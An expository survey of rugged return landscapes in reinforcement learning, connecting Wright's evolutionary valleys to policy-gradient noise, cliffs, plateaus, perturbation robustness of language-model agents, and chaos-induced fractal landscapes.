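# Rugged return landscapes and valley crossing in reinforcement learning

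## What a return landscape is, and why evolution gets stuck in valleys

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program, today usually a neural network, acts, a rule scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used it on board games, video games and robots, and now also use it to train language models to reason. Natural selection works by trial and error too, and biologists have long worried that it can stall. A species may keep a mediocre design because every small change makes it worse, even though several changes together would make it better. Biologists picture the species on a low hill, separated from a higher one by a valley. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning stalls for the same reason, partly because people use "stuck" to describe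 several different problems.

### Policies, rollouts and expected return

A policy is the rule by which the program chooses. For each situation it gives a probability to each possible action. When the policy is a neural network, its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, the parameters or weights, which researchers write together as θ. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, such as one game played to the end, and its return R is the total reward collected along the way. Two rollouts from the same θ can have different returns, because the policy chooses at random and the environment may add luck of its own. Training therefore aims at the average, the expected return:

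J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where τ is a rollout drawn from the policy with parameters θ.

Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, write the objective in this form and call J, as a function of the weights, the "reward surface". *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) uses "return landscape" for the same object. With only two weights, one could draw it as a map with the weights as coordinates and J as the height. Many algorithms also discount, so that later rewards count for less, but Sullivan and colleagues leave discounting out of their plots because the usual discounted update is not the gradient of any surface.

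In a toy example, a machine has two levers. The right one gives a reward of 1 and the left one gives 0, and a rollout is a single pull. The policy has one parameter θ and pulls the right lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected return J(θ) is therefore p, which is 0.5 at θ = 0 and about 0.88 at θ = 2. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0.

The learner can't compute this curve directly because it isn't told which lever gives the reward. Instead, it can pull levers and multiply each reward by the direction in θ that would have made that pull more likely. At θ = 0, a right pull contributes 1 × 0.5 and a left pull contributes nothing, so the average over many pulls is 0.25, the slope of the curve. With only ten pulls the estimate is noisy, and could be 0.35 with seven right pulls or 0.15 with three. An estimate made this way is called a policy gradient. Practical methods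 usually replace the raw reward with the "advantage", which is how much better an action did than the policy does on average.

### Two genes and a valley

The landscape picture comes from the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who presented it to a congress of geneticists in 1932. Wright described a "rugged field" of gene combinations in which "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", while countless higher peaks may lie beyond valleys (reprinted in Pigliucci, 2008, *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes*). He saw the central problem of evolution as how a species gets from a lower peak to a higher one.

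A decade later Wright (1942), in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution*, set out the mathematics. Let q be the share of a gene variant in a large, randomly breeding population, and W the population's mean fitness. If each combination of genes has a constant fitness, selection changes q in each generation by

Δq = [q(1 − q) / 2W] × dW/dq.

So the population moves up the gradient of mean fitness, much as a policy moves up the gradient of expected return. The factor q(1 − q) corresponds to p(1 − p) in the lever machine, and both make change slow while one alternative is rare. The population stops close to a peak, slightly off it because new mutations keep arriving, and cannot reach any higher peaks elsewhere.

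Two genes are enough for evolution to get stuck. Suppose an organism with neither of two possible mutations has a fitness of 1.00, either mutation alone lowers it to 0.95, and both together raise it to 1.05. The genes interact strongly enough that two individually harmful mutations are beneficial together. If their effects simply added up, the double mutant would have a fitness of 0.90. The organism with neither mutation is at a fitness peak because gaining either one lowers its fitness. The double mutant is at a higher peak because losing either mutation takes it from 1.05 to 0.95.

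The same thing shows up in the mean fitness of a population. Suppose a share a of its members carries the first change and a share b the second, each member has one copy of each gene, and the two combine at random. Mean fitness is then

W = 1 − 0.05a − 0.05b + 0.15ab.

Spreading the first change raises W only where b is above one third. Below that, carriers of the first change seldom also have the second, and selection removes both. Wright's own example uses smaller effects, with two recessive variants that each lower fitness by 0.001 alone but together raise it by 0.01. He found two stable states, one with each variant at a frequency of about 0.1 and a better one with each at about 0.999, and he supposed that most of the species is at the worse one "for historical reasons". He proposed that a species could escape if it were split into small, partly isolated groups, some of which would drift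 across the valley by chance. How often that works depends on population size, mutation rate and the depth of the valley.

Geneticists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, meaning that two changes are each harmful alone but helpful together. Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes*, showed that a landscape cannot have several peaks without it. The argument is simple if no two genotypes have equal fitness. Among all the chains of single changes that connect two peaks, let m be the lowest point of the chain whose lowest point is highest. Its neighbours on the chain, u and v, are both fitter than m and differ from each other by two changes. Making those changes in the other order gives a fourth genotype, also one step from both u and v. This genotype must be less fit than m, because otherwise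 replacing m with it would give a chain with a higher lowest point. Both two-step routes between u and v therefore pass through a genotype less fit than either, as in the two-gene example.

The converse is false, which matters for neural networks. Suppose the example has a third gene. Changing it alone gives 1.01, adding the first change gives 1.02, and adding the second gives 1.04. Reversing the third change then gives 1.05, as before. Every step on this path is an increase. Each of the first two changes is still harmful on its own, but the population can avoid the dip by temporarily changing the third gene, which the two-gene example left out.

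Measured landscapes can still be rugged. Dawid, Kiviet and colleagues (2010), in *Multiple peaks and reciprocal sign epistasis*, studied the lac repressor, a bacterial protein that switches genes off, and the stretch of DNA it binds. They found 19 optima, and every direct path between peaks passed through a marked drop in repression. They found reciprocal sign epistasis at the low points of the best paths, as the theory requires. Height here measures repression, not bacterial survival, and the map covers only the variants they examined, so a detour through some other mutation remains possible.

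Wright knew that a population might find a way around a valley. In a 1931 letter to the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, quoted in Plutynski's *The Rise and Fall of the Adaptive Landscape?*, he granted that more dimensions make a continuously upward path from one point to another likelier. He conservatively estimated that a faithful picture of the landscape would need about 9,000 dimensions. The biologist Sergey Gavrilets later went much further, arguing that in spaces of very many dimensions, fit genotypes tend to form connected ridges that run through the whole space, so a population can change a great deal without crossing a valley.

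Critics also object that Wright switched between a map of single genotypes and a map of whole populations, and that genotypes can't be arranged on a plane in any meaningful order. Pigliucci thinks the metaphor has misled biologists for decades. These objections have little force against J(θ), where the axes are real numbers that vary smoothly, but the complaint about dimensions applies in full.

### Why supervised training seems to meet fewer traps

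In supervised training, a network learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers, and the loss, a measure of its error, is a fixed function of the weights. The usual explanation for why this works depends on both the fixed loss and the number of dimensions. A point is a real trap only if the loss rises in every direction from it, and with millions of directions, there is nearly always one that leads down. Dauphin (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, therefore attributed slow training to saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, and which are surrounded by plateaus that can look like a local minimum. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this argument relies on a conjecture, that most local minima are nearly as good as the best one, and leaves open whether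 minima or saddles do more harm. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014) followed networks along their training paths and found no evidence that either kind of obstacle had slowed them, but it cautions that gradient descent may work well only on problems where such obstacles are absent.

### What changes in reinforcement learning

The data no longer stay fixed, because a policy learns from its own rollouts, so a poor policy collects poor data. In the lever machine, when θ is about −4.6, the policy pulls the paying lever with probability p of about 0.01. The slope of J is then p(1 − p), or roughly 0.01. A supervised learner with the same weights, told that the right lever is correct, follows the slope of log p instead, which is 1 − p, or 0.99. That slope is a hundred times steeper. About 90% of the policy's batches of ten pulls also contain no reward, and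 the gradient estimated from those batches is exactly zero.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, identify this extra factor of p as the source of plateaus that supervised training of the same model does not have. Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. One of the three parameters is shared, and it pushes both situations towards the same action, so learning one tends to undo the other. Write J₁ and J₂ for the probability of acting correctly in each. Under the exact policy gradient, J₁ changes at the rate

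2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂).

The first term is the policy's own progress in situation one, and the second is the interference from situation two. When J₁ is small, the first term shrinks in proportion to J₁² and the second only in proportion to J₁, so the interference outweighs the progress. Performance in situation one therefore falls until the policy has nearly mastered situation two. The policy then changes very slowly near a saddle point where J₁ is almost 0 and J₂ is almost 1. One in five runs that started from low performance went through a period when expected return rose at a rate of 0.00001 or less. With supervised updates, the interference is just as strong but the saddle points disappear. They also disappear if the program gathers its data by acting uniformly at random.

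This example demonstrates a mechanism well but is weak evidence of how common it is. Supervised training of such a small model is an easy problem with a single optimum, so we can infer little from its smooth progress about deep networks, where Dauphin expects plateaus under supervised training as well. The example also has no valley, because total expected return rises very slowly on the way to the optimum but never falls.

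Reward may also be rare. In a game that rewards only reaching a distant goal, large regions of weights can all score zero, and Sullivan and colleagues found a broad region like this around their trained agent for the Atari game Private Eye. The gradient also has to be estimated from samples. Supervised training usually estimates its gradient from small batches of examples too, and *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* lists variance in that estimate among the main difficulties, but the variance can be far worse in reinforcement learning. Sullivan and colleagues used a million steps of play for one high-quality estimate, and they cite work by Ilyas and colleagues in which estimates from few samples were rarely better than a random direction.

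### Noise, cliffs, plateaus and valleys

All of this can make a training curve jagged or flat, and the curve alone does not reveal the cause.

Sampling noise is error in a measured return or gradient that shrinks as one averages more rollouts. On the lever machine at θ = 0, an average over 100 pulls is typically off by 0.05, and an average over 10,000 pulls by 0.005. With 100 pulls each, the measured returns of two neighbouring policies can easily differ by 0.1 even when their expected returns are practically equal. A plot of such measurements looks rugged even if J is smooth. One can test for sampling noise by holding the weights fixed and measuring again with more rollouts. More rollouts also reduce the noise, as does an estimator with less variance.

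A cliff is a place where a short step in the weights causes a steep drop in expected return. More rollouts show the drop more clearly but don't remove it. To find a cliff, a researcher moves the weights along a line, often the gradient direction, and carefully measures the return at each point. The remedy is to keep each update small.

"Short" and "steep" need a scale, though. Sullivan and colleagues note that any maximum can look like a cliff if the step is long enough, or like a plateau if it is short enough, so they give all their gradient directions the same length. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* faced a similar problem when it measured how far one can perturb a policy's weights before the policy no longer solves its task. It compared evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well, with PPO, a standard policy-gradient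 method that restrains each update. The policies from evolution strategies tolerated perturbations 2.2 to 5.7 times larger, depending on the threshold for counting the task as solved.

On a plateau the return hardly changes, so the gradient gives almost no direction. Schaul and colleagues formally define a plateau as a point where the learning curve stops slowing down and begins to speed up again, and they measure its flatness by the rate of improvement there, ε. Passing it takes on the order of 1/ε steps. A plateau is easy to mistake for a peak, but a wider search can tell them apart by finding better policies that are reachable without lowering the return. Smaller steps make a plateau harder to escape, while it helps to have wider exploration, more frequent reward, or a starting policy that already succeeds now and then.

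A valley is a region of lower return between the current solution and a better one. (In work on supervised training, height stands for error, so the "spurious valleys" in that literature are places to escape rather than barriers to cross.) The existence of a valley is the hardest of these claims to establish, because every route to the better solution must pass through lower return. A dip on the straight line between two policies isn't enough, as the three-gene detour showed, and failing to find a route without a dip doesn't prove that none exists. A valley in parameter space (the set of possible weights) also need not be a valley in behaviour space (the set of possible strategies), or vice versa, since a small change of weights can alter several habits at once. If the valley is real, averaging more rollouts only measures the drop more precisely, and following the gradient more accurately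 leads back to the old peak. Getting across takes a jump, some tolerance for temporary losses, or a different reward.

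## Measured return landscapes: true ruggedness and sampling noise

Researchers estimate J(θ) by running the policy at selected sets of weights and averaging the returns, so the measured landscape depends on which weights they chose and how many rollouts they averaged. The best-known measurements date from 2018 to 2023 and come from simulated robots and video games. Several show jagged landscapes, but only some of the jaggedness remains after careful averaging. In 2026, two groups made similar measurements on language models.

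### Drawing a slice through weight space

A policy network has thousands or millions of weights, and a plot has room for two. A researcher therefore takes a trained policy with weights θ, chooses two directions d₁ and d₂ in weight space, and measures the return at

θ + a·d₁ + b·d₂

for a grid of values of a and b. Sullivan and colleagues mostly used grids of 31 by 31 points with 200,000 steps of play at each point, which comes to about 190 million steps per plot.

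Random directions are the obvious choice, but their length needs care. Many networks use an activation function, ReLU, that passes positive signals on unchanged and blocks negative ones. In such a network one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten and divide those of the next by ten without changing the policy's behaviour. A random step of fixed length would then be small beside the first layer's weights and large beside the second's, so the same policy could look robust or fragile depending on how its weights happened to be scaled. Filter normalisation, a technique from research on image classifiers, corrects for this by matching each piece of the random direction to the weights it will disturb:

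d_ij ← (d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) × ‖θ_ij‖.

Here i is the layer, j is a filter (the group of weights that feeds one unit), and ‖·‖ means length. A step of a = 0.1 changes every filter by a tenth of its length. Most of the plots by Sullivan and colleagues run from −1 to 1, so near the edges the change is as large as the weights themselves, far larger than a single training update.

Training follows the gradient, though, and a random slice runs almost at right angles to it. In a space of 10,000 weights, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.01. A slice along the gradient shows how return changes in the direction of the next update. It needs a different length convention, so comparing the two kinds of slice by eye is risky.

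A two-dimensional slice leaves out nearly every direction in parameter space. A peak in the slice may sit on a slope that rises in a third direction, and a path outside the slice may join two peaks that look separate, as in the three-gene detour. Plots of slices therefore can't always explain why one agent learns better than another. In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) trained PPO on standard robot tasks with different action encodings, such as joint torques or target positions, and plotted the surfaces. On Reacher, where an arm has to reach a target, the torque version learned poorly, and the surface of the loss that PPO optimises was visibly rugged, with many local optima, which offers an explanation for the poor learning. On Walker-walk, the surfaces for two encodings looked much the same although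 one version learned far better than the other, so the plots don't explain the difference.

The Reacher result also means that ruggedness depends partly on how engineers set up the problem. The arm and its goal stayed the same, and only the meaning of the network's outputs changed.

### Jagged plots from too few samples

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested how accurately practical algorithms estimate the gradient. They studied PPO and its predecessor TRPO, which also restrains each update, on three simulated robots called Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. Standard implementations estimate the gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs, each made up of a situation and the action the policy took in it. The researchers computed the cosine between this estimate and a nearly exact gradient from ten million pairs. A cosine of 1 means the directions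 agree, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they partly oppose each other.

The usual estimates aligned poorly with the nearly exact gradient, and some had a cosine of zero or below. Alignment was worst on Humanoid, the hardest of the three tasks, and it declined as training went on. One reason may be that pairs from the same rollout are closely related, so a batch of 2,000 holds less information than 2,000 independent pairs would. A robot that stays upright for 1,000 steps fills the whole batch in two rollouts, so a better policy can leave the algorithm with fewer independent samples.

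The same researchers then plotted the return landscape around a partly trained Humanoid policy several times, using more rollouts per point each time. One axis followed the algorithm's update and the other a random direction. The surface looked too jagged to tell good points from bad with few rollouts, but fairly smooth with many. Only the averaging had changed, so the spiky plots are mainly evidence of noisy measurement, though they are easily mistaken for evidence of a rugged landscape. The smooth plots are limited too, because they cover two directions around one policy and each point averages over the policy's random choices of action.

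The robots kept improving on such poor gradients partly because a small cosine can still carry a useful signal. With 10,000 weights, a cosine of 0.1 is about ten times what is typical for a random direction, and many short steps with a slight bias in the right direction add up. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to explain this fully.

Their results on value networks support the same conclusion. A value network predicts the return from each situation, and the algorithm subtracts this prediction, called a baseline, from the actual return to reduce variance. On Walker2d the predictions were off by about 50%. With 2,000 pairs, the value network only slightly improved the agreement between repeated gradient estimates, yet agents trained without any baseline earned just over a tenth as much reward.

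Gradient estimates have large errors, but the size of the error is a poor guide to how well a policy will learn. Schneider and colleagues later compared gradient quality with learning across their action encodings. They used ten million samples for the reference gradient, whereas PPO's default settings in their software use 64 for each gradient step. On Reacher, the encodings that led to better learning had less accurate gradients. Walker-walk showed the same pattern for the first 700,000 steps and the opposite one afterwards. Training with 100,000 samples per gradient instead of 64 did not always help. They suspect that good learning can itself make gradient estimates less accurate, because the true gradient is small near an optimum and a modest error can reverse the estimate's direction. They also suspect that noise can help learning by sometimes knocking a policy out of a shallow local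 optimum.

### When the algorithm climbs a different function

An update can also lower the return because the algorithm was never climbing the return in the first place. PPO and TRPO collect rollouts with the current policy π and use them to maximise a surrogate objective. Before any restraint on the size of the update, it is

L(θ) = E[ (π_θ(a|s) / π(a|s)) × A(s, a) ],

where s is a situation, a is the action that π took there, and A is the advantage of that action. The ratio gives more weight to actions that the new policy π_θ would choose more often.

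On the lever machine, the surrogate L exactly matches the gain in expected return. At θ = 0 the right lever has an advantage of 0.5 and the left one −0.5. For a new policy that pulls right with probability 0.88, L is 0.88 × 0.5 − 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.38, and expected return rises by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.88. The match breaks down when a rollout has several steps, because a new policy's early actions can lead to situations that the old policy seldom met, while L still averages over the situations the old policy did meet. L is therefore reliable only close to the old policy. TRPO limits how far the action probabilities may move in one update. PPO gives no further credit once a ratio has moved more than a set amount in the direction the advantage favours, and these experiments set that limit at 20%.

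Ilyas and colleagues plotted the surrogate and the true return over the same slices. The two surfaces agreed fairly well early in training, but later, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the true return. When they repeated the comparison with several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's updates came much closer to matching the true return, so sampling noise explains most of TRPO's mismatch. With PPO, steps that improved the surrogate still led to lower return.

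A sudden drop on a PPO training curve is thus weak evidence for a cliff, because the policy may have moved steadily downhill on the true landscape while the surrogate rose. Side-by-side plots by Schneider and colleagues show a similar disagreement between the reward surface and the loss surface, so a plot of one is not a reliable guide to the other.

### Cliffs along the gradient

Sullivan and colleagues widened the survey in 2022 to 27 environments: five simple control problems, ten simulated robots and twelve Atari games. Around trained PPO policies, the simple problems had broad peaks that often filled the plot, while several games with rare rewards showed short spikes. For each of four environments, the researchers trained 18 policies from different random seeds and plotted the surface around each policy. Surfaces from the same environment looked much alike.

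They also measured return along the gradient at checkpoints throughout training. Each line covered a distance of 0.4 in weight space, with more points near the policy to catch early drops. In many of these lines, the return stayed level or rose briefly, then fell sharply. These cliffs appeared occasionally in almost every environment. The most extreme were in easy problems like CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, and Inverted Double Pendulum. In Inverted Double Pendulum, the return fell much faster along the gradient than against it. The choice of scale can't explain this difference, because both directions share the same scale.

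A cliff on a plot may be harmless if training never reaches it. Sullivan and colleagues tested this by selecting 12 checkpoints with a cliff ahead and 12 without. They continued training from each for 2,048 steps, using either PPO or A2C, an older policy-gradient method that has no comparable limit on its updates. They measured the return over 1,000 episodes before and after, and repeated the trial ten times per checkpoint. With one combination of settings, A2C's return fell by 7.0% on average at the cliff checkpoints and rose by 4.4% at the others. Across all eight combinations, its return always fell at the cliff checkpoints, and it rose at the others in all but one. PPO's return never changed by more than 0.4% on average.

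These results suggest that the cliffs are unlikely to be plotting artefacts, since a separate training run lost return where the plots predicted a loss. Sullivan and colleagues see PPO's steady performance as a reason for its success, but this is less certain because PPO also gained almost nothing at the checkpoints without cliffs, where A2C gained several per cent. PPO may avoid cliffs, or it may have hardly moved in 2,048 steps. The researchers also varied the learning rate and batch length so that updates would go far enough to reach a cliff. They present the test as proof that cliffs can do harm, and leave open how often this happens in ordinary training.

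The spikes in the Atari surfaces need a separate check for sampling noise. Sullivan and colleagues report how much single returns varied at each point and the standard error, which is the typical error in the average return. The values below are averaged over each surface and given as percentages of the mean return.

| Environment | Standard deviation of single returns | Standard error of the plotted average |
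|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 21% | 0.3% |
| CartPole | 38% | 0.7% |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 42% | 0.7% |
| Breakout | 119% | 22% |
| Venture | 742% | 32% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 560% | 65% |

In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with very rare rewards, two neighbouring policies with exactly the same expected return would typically differ on the plot by about 90% of the mean. Noise alone could therefore produce many of the spikes there, and a good share of those in Venture. The 18 repeated plots for Montezuma's Revenge don't rule this out, because noise would make every repeat look similarly spiky. The paper's text gives one or two million steps per point for games with sparse rewards, but its list of settings gives 200,000 for these two. If the smaller figure is right, using a million steps per point would have reduced the error for Montezuma's Revenge to about 29%.

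For CartPole and Inverted Double Pendulum, the error is below 1%, and a steep fall in return is many times larger. So the evidence for real cliffs is strongest in the easy control problems and weakest in the hard games whose surfaces look most rugged.

### Ruggedness that averaging cannot remove

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, removed sampling noise from the return. They evaluated deterministic policies in simulators with deterministic physics and started every rollout from the same state, so a given set of weights always produces the same return.

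A training algorithm computes each update from a random batch of experience, so a different batch gives a slightly different update. Rahn and colleagues computed 1,000 single updates from the same set of weights, each with its own batch, and recorded the return of each resulting policy. They call the distribution of these returns the post-update return distribution. They measured it for 600 policies, taking ten checkpoints from each of 20 training runs per algorithm. The algorithms were PPO, TD3 and SAC, the last two of which learn from a store of past experience.

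Policies with about the same average return after an update turned out to have very different spreads. Some stayed close to the average whatever the batch, and others had a long tail of bad outcomes. The researchers describe that tail with the left-tail probability:

LTP = P(0 ≤ Y < ½ × mode(Y)),

where Y is the return after one update and the mode is its most common value, which they read off a histogram with 100 bins. If the most common return is 4,000, the left-tail probability is the share of updates that leave the policy with less than 2,000. The mode suits this purpose better than the mean, because a long tail drags the mean away from what most updates produce. For some policies, roughly one update in ten landed in the tail.

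To see why those rollouts fail, Rahn and colleagues paired successful and failing rollouts from the same neighbourhood and compared their rewards step by step. The two robots usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. In Walker2d it fell over, which ended the rollout. In HalfCheetah, where a fall doesn't end the rollout, the robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, and only sometimes recovered. The damaged policy still walked well, and its low return came from a single mistake rather than from worse walking throughout. The researchers liken this to the sensitivity to starting conditions that others had found in CartPole.

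Gait also affected the distribution of returns. Of two Hopper policies with similar returns, one moved in a curved gait that was sometimes faster but prone to falling, and its return distribution had a thick left tail. The other hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and its returns clustered tightly around the average. A single score does not show this difference, which matters to anyone who plans to train the policy further.

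Sampling still plays a part in these experiments, because steps computed from different sampled batches differ. But on a smooth landscape, steps this short would lead to similar returns. Larger batches would make the steps more alike without changing the return at any point they reach. Random action choices can't explain the spread in returns either, because these policies are deterministic.

The smooth Humanoid surface that Ilyas and colleagues found need not contradict this, because the two groups measured different functions. Rahn and colleagues plotted the return of a deterministic policy from one starting state, and report similar effects from other states. Ilyas and colleagues averaged over random actions, and an average of many jagged curves can be smooth. A landscape may therefore be rugged for each fixed course of action but much smoother in expected return, which the policy gradient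 follows. Neither study measured both functions around the same policies, so it is unclear how much of the ruggedness remains in J.

### Training for sturdier policies

If equally good policies differ in fragility, an algorithm can try to prefer the less fragile ones. Rahn and colleagues tested a rule for doing this on top of TD3. After each proposed update, the algorithm samples many possible next updates and averages the worst of the resulting returns. If that average is clearly lower than it was before the proposed update, the algorithm undoes the update. Over 40 gradient steps from the same starting policies, this rule reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 did. Less fragile policies were evidently reachable from many fragile ones, but the rule requires many extra rollouts for every decision.

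Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a method that needed less computation. They replaced PPO's value network with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns from a state, and lowered the advantage where the predicted distribution had heavy tails. They measured the spread of post-update returns on four simulated robots, averaged over ten training runs each. In Walker2D the standard deviation fell from 799 under PPO to 196, and in Hopper from 234 to 58, with comparable final returns. The rejection rule from 2023 reduced it less, to 643 and 207. In HalfCheetah, however, the new method increased the standard deviation from 265 to 413.

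Their explanation is that the penalty helps where the value network tracks actual returns badly. The correlation between its values and the post-update returns was 0.20 in Walker2D and 0.74 in HalfCheetah. These figures fit the explanation, but HalfCheetah is the only one of the four tasks with a strong correlation, so the explanation rests on a single contrasting case. The measurements do support the more modest claim that fragility is not simply a property of the task, because changing the training rule on the same robot altered the spread by a factor of about four.

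*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* reports that evolution strategies found policies with wider neighbourhoods than PPO did in every simple control and grid-navigation setting. To measure a policy's neighbourhood width, random noise is added to each layer, with length equal to a fraction ε of the length of that layer's weight vector, and ε is increased until half of the perturbed policies no longer solve the task. A policy solves the task if its return is at least halfway from an untrained network's return to the best method's return.

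PPO's neighbourhood was as narrow along its actual updates as in random directions. The measurement was repeated along those updates because testing only random directions might favour evolution strategies, which train with random disturbances, over PPO, which follows gradients. Only one PPO variant, which periodically resets inactive units, had a neighbourhood about twice as wide along its own updates as in random directions.

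The likely reason is that the two methods maximise different things. Evolution strategies maximise the average return of many disturbed copies of a policy. If a policy has a return of 100 but most of its disturbed copies have a return of 20, that average is little more than 20, and the search moves towards policies with lower returns whose disturbed copies do better. On HalfCheetah, however, the gradient methods reached higher returns than the evolutionary ones, and the paper suggests that good policies there are finely tuned, so averaging hides them.

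### Language models under perturbation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, applied similar tests to language-model agents, which act by writing text commands. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on two tasks. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description, and in ALFWorld, it carries out household chores in a text simulation. After training, they multiplied the signals inside the network's feed-forward layers by random factors close to 1, which is equivalent to rescaling parts of the weight matrices.

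When the factors had a standard deviation of 0.2, success fell from 57% to 19% on WebShop and from 88% to 65% on ALFWorld. Removing the least important 20% of the feed-forward channels cut success to 2% on WebShop and 42% on ALFWorld. With 500 test tasks on WebShop, the sampling error in a single success rate is only about two percentage points, too small to explain these losses. Plots of success against the strength of two fixed noise patterns showed sharp cliffs for ordinarily trained agents.

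These results support only limited conclusions about reinforcement learning. The disturbances imitate compression and low-precision hardware, and their size isn't based on that of a training update, so the cliffs may lie well beyond the reach of the next update. The main comparison also includes only agents trained with reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that training caused the fragility. Showing that would require running the same test on the model before reinforcement learning and comparing the result with that model's own undisturbed success rate. Long tasks may be fragile however the agent was trained, because one wrong command early on can spoil everything after it.

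Adding noise during training helped only when the researchers used their own method, which puts less noise on the channels to which performance is most sensitive. The WebShop agent trained this way kept a 30% success rate under the same disturbance. Equal noise on all channels did not produce a more robust agent, which had 18% success.

Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, measured flatness in a model trained to solve mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong, and a policy-gradient method called GRPO, which scores each answer against others sampled for the same question. To this they added sharpness-aware minimisation. At regular intervals, the algorithm takes a short trial step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss L fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies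 it to the original weights:

θ_new = θ − α∇L(θ + ε*), with ε* = ρ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖,

where α is the learning rate. The update thus lowers the loss at a bad nearby point, which favours regions where the neighbours are good too.

Small random disturbances of the weights raised the loss by 0.443 on average after ordinary GRPO, and by 0.060 after the sharpness-aware version. The second model therefore sits in a flatter region of the loss, but not necessarily of the return. The loss was measured on a fixed batch of 32 questions with answers already written. Disturbing the weights changed how probable those answers were, but the model wrote no new ones, so we can't tell from these figures whether it would still have solved the problems. Ilyas and colleagues found a mismatch between the surrogate and the reward, which is a reason not to assume that it would.

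Kim and colleagues report a possible benefit in actual answers. The chance that at least one of 256 sampled answers was correct averaged 67.3% with the sharpness-aware version and 64.8% without it. The average rose in all six pairings of two small models with three training algorithms, but each method had only three runs, and the 95% intervals overlapped in every pairing. But when Wang and colleagues applied sharpness-aware minimisation to the feed-forward channels of their WebShop agent, it lowered success from 57% to 52% without any disturbance and from 19% to 15% with the noise.

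## Why a tiny parameter change can alter the return sharply

In the last section, a small update sometimes made a robot fall over even though it still walked well. One possible explanation is chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences grow with each step, so two almost identical rollouts soon have little in common. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) concluded in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that this growth can make the return landscape fractal in some control tasks, meaning that it stays jagged however far one zooms in. The landscape then has no gradient for an algorithm to estimate.

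### Stretching against discounting

The theorem applies when both the policy and the physics are deterministic. The policy always takes the same action in a given state, and the current state and action determine the next state. The rollout never ends, and a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

Two rollouts whose starting states are a tiny distance δ apart will be roughly δe^(λt) apart after t steps, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The rollouts converge if λ is negative. If λ is 0.05, the gap grows by about 5% a step and doubles every 14 steps.

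Discounting works against this growth. If rewards vary smoothly with the state, the two rewards at step t differ by at most a multiple of the gap, so after discounting they differ by at most a multiple of

δe^((λ + log γ)t),

where log is the natural logarithm. When λ is below −log γ, these terms shrink and their sum is proportional to δ. Halving the gap then halves the bound on the difference in return. A function with this property is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

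When λ is above −log γ, the terms grow, but only for a while. The states stay inside a bounded region, so the gap stops growing after about T = log(1/δ)/λ steps, if we measure distance in units of the region's size. After that only discounting limits the difference. The remaining rewards contribute at most a multiple of γ^T, which equals δ^(−log γ/λ), and the terms before T add up to something of the same order. If V is the return from a given starting state, then

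|V(s′) − V(s)| ≤ Cδ^α, with α = −log γ / λ.

The return is Hölder continuous with exponent α if a parameter change of size δ changes it by at most Cδ^α, for some constant C. Lipschitz continuity is the case α = 1. When α is below 1, the bound allows the return to change arbitrarily steeply, because Cδ^α divided by δ grows without limit as δ shrinks.

With γ = 0.99, the threshold −log γ is about 0.01. A system with λ = 0.05 is well above it, and α is about 0.2. Making the starting gap 1,000 times smaller delays full divergence by log(1,000)/0.05, or about 138 steps. Discounting over those steps multiplies rewards by 0.99^138, or about a quarter, so the bound on the change in return shrinks only about fourfold. With γ = 0.9, the threshold would be about 0.105, and the same system's return would be Lipschitz.

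Changing the weights is more complicated than changing the starting state, because it can alter every action. Wang and colleagues split the difference in return between an old policy θ and a new policy θ′ into one term per step. For each state on the new policy's rollout, they take the return from using the new action once and then following the old policy, and subtract the return from following the old policy throughout. The discounted sum of these terms is exactly the difference in return. A single changed action moves the next state by an amount proportional to ‖θ′ − θ‖, and the gap then grows under the old policy as before. Each term is therefore at most a multiple of ‖θ′ − θ‖^α, provided the same bound on this growth holds at every state on the rollout. So J(θ) has the same exponent of about 0.2, and the bound again shrinks only about fourfold when the parameter change is 1,000 times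 smaller.

### A limit on roughness

The theorem gives only an upper bound on how much the return can change, so the actual change may be smaller. Wang and colleagues note that if every state gives the same reward, the landscape is flat however chaotic the motion is. Above the threshold, the usual guarantee that a gradient exists no longer holds, though a gradient may still exist.

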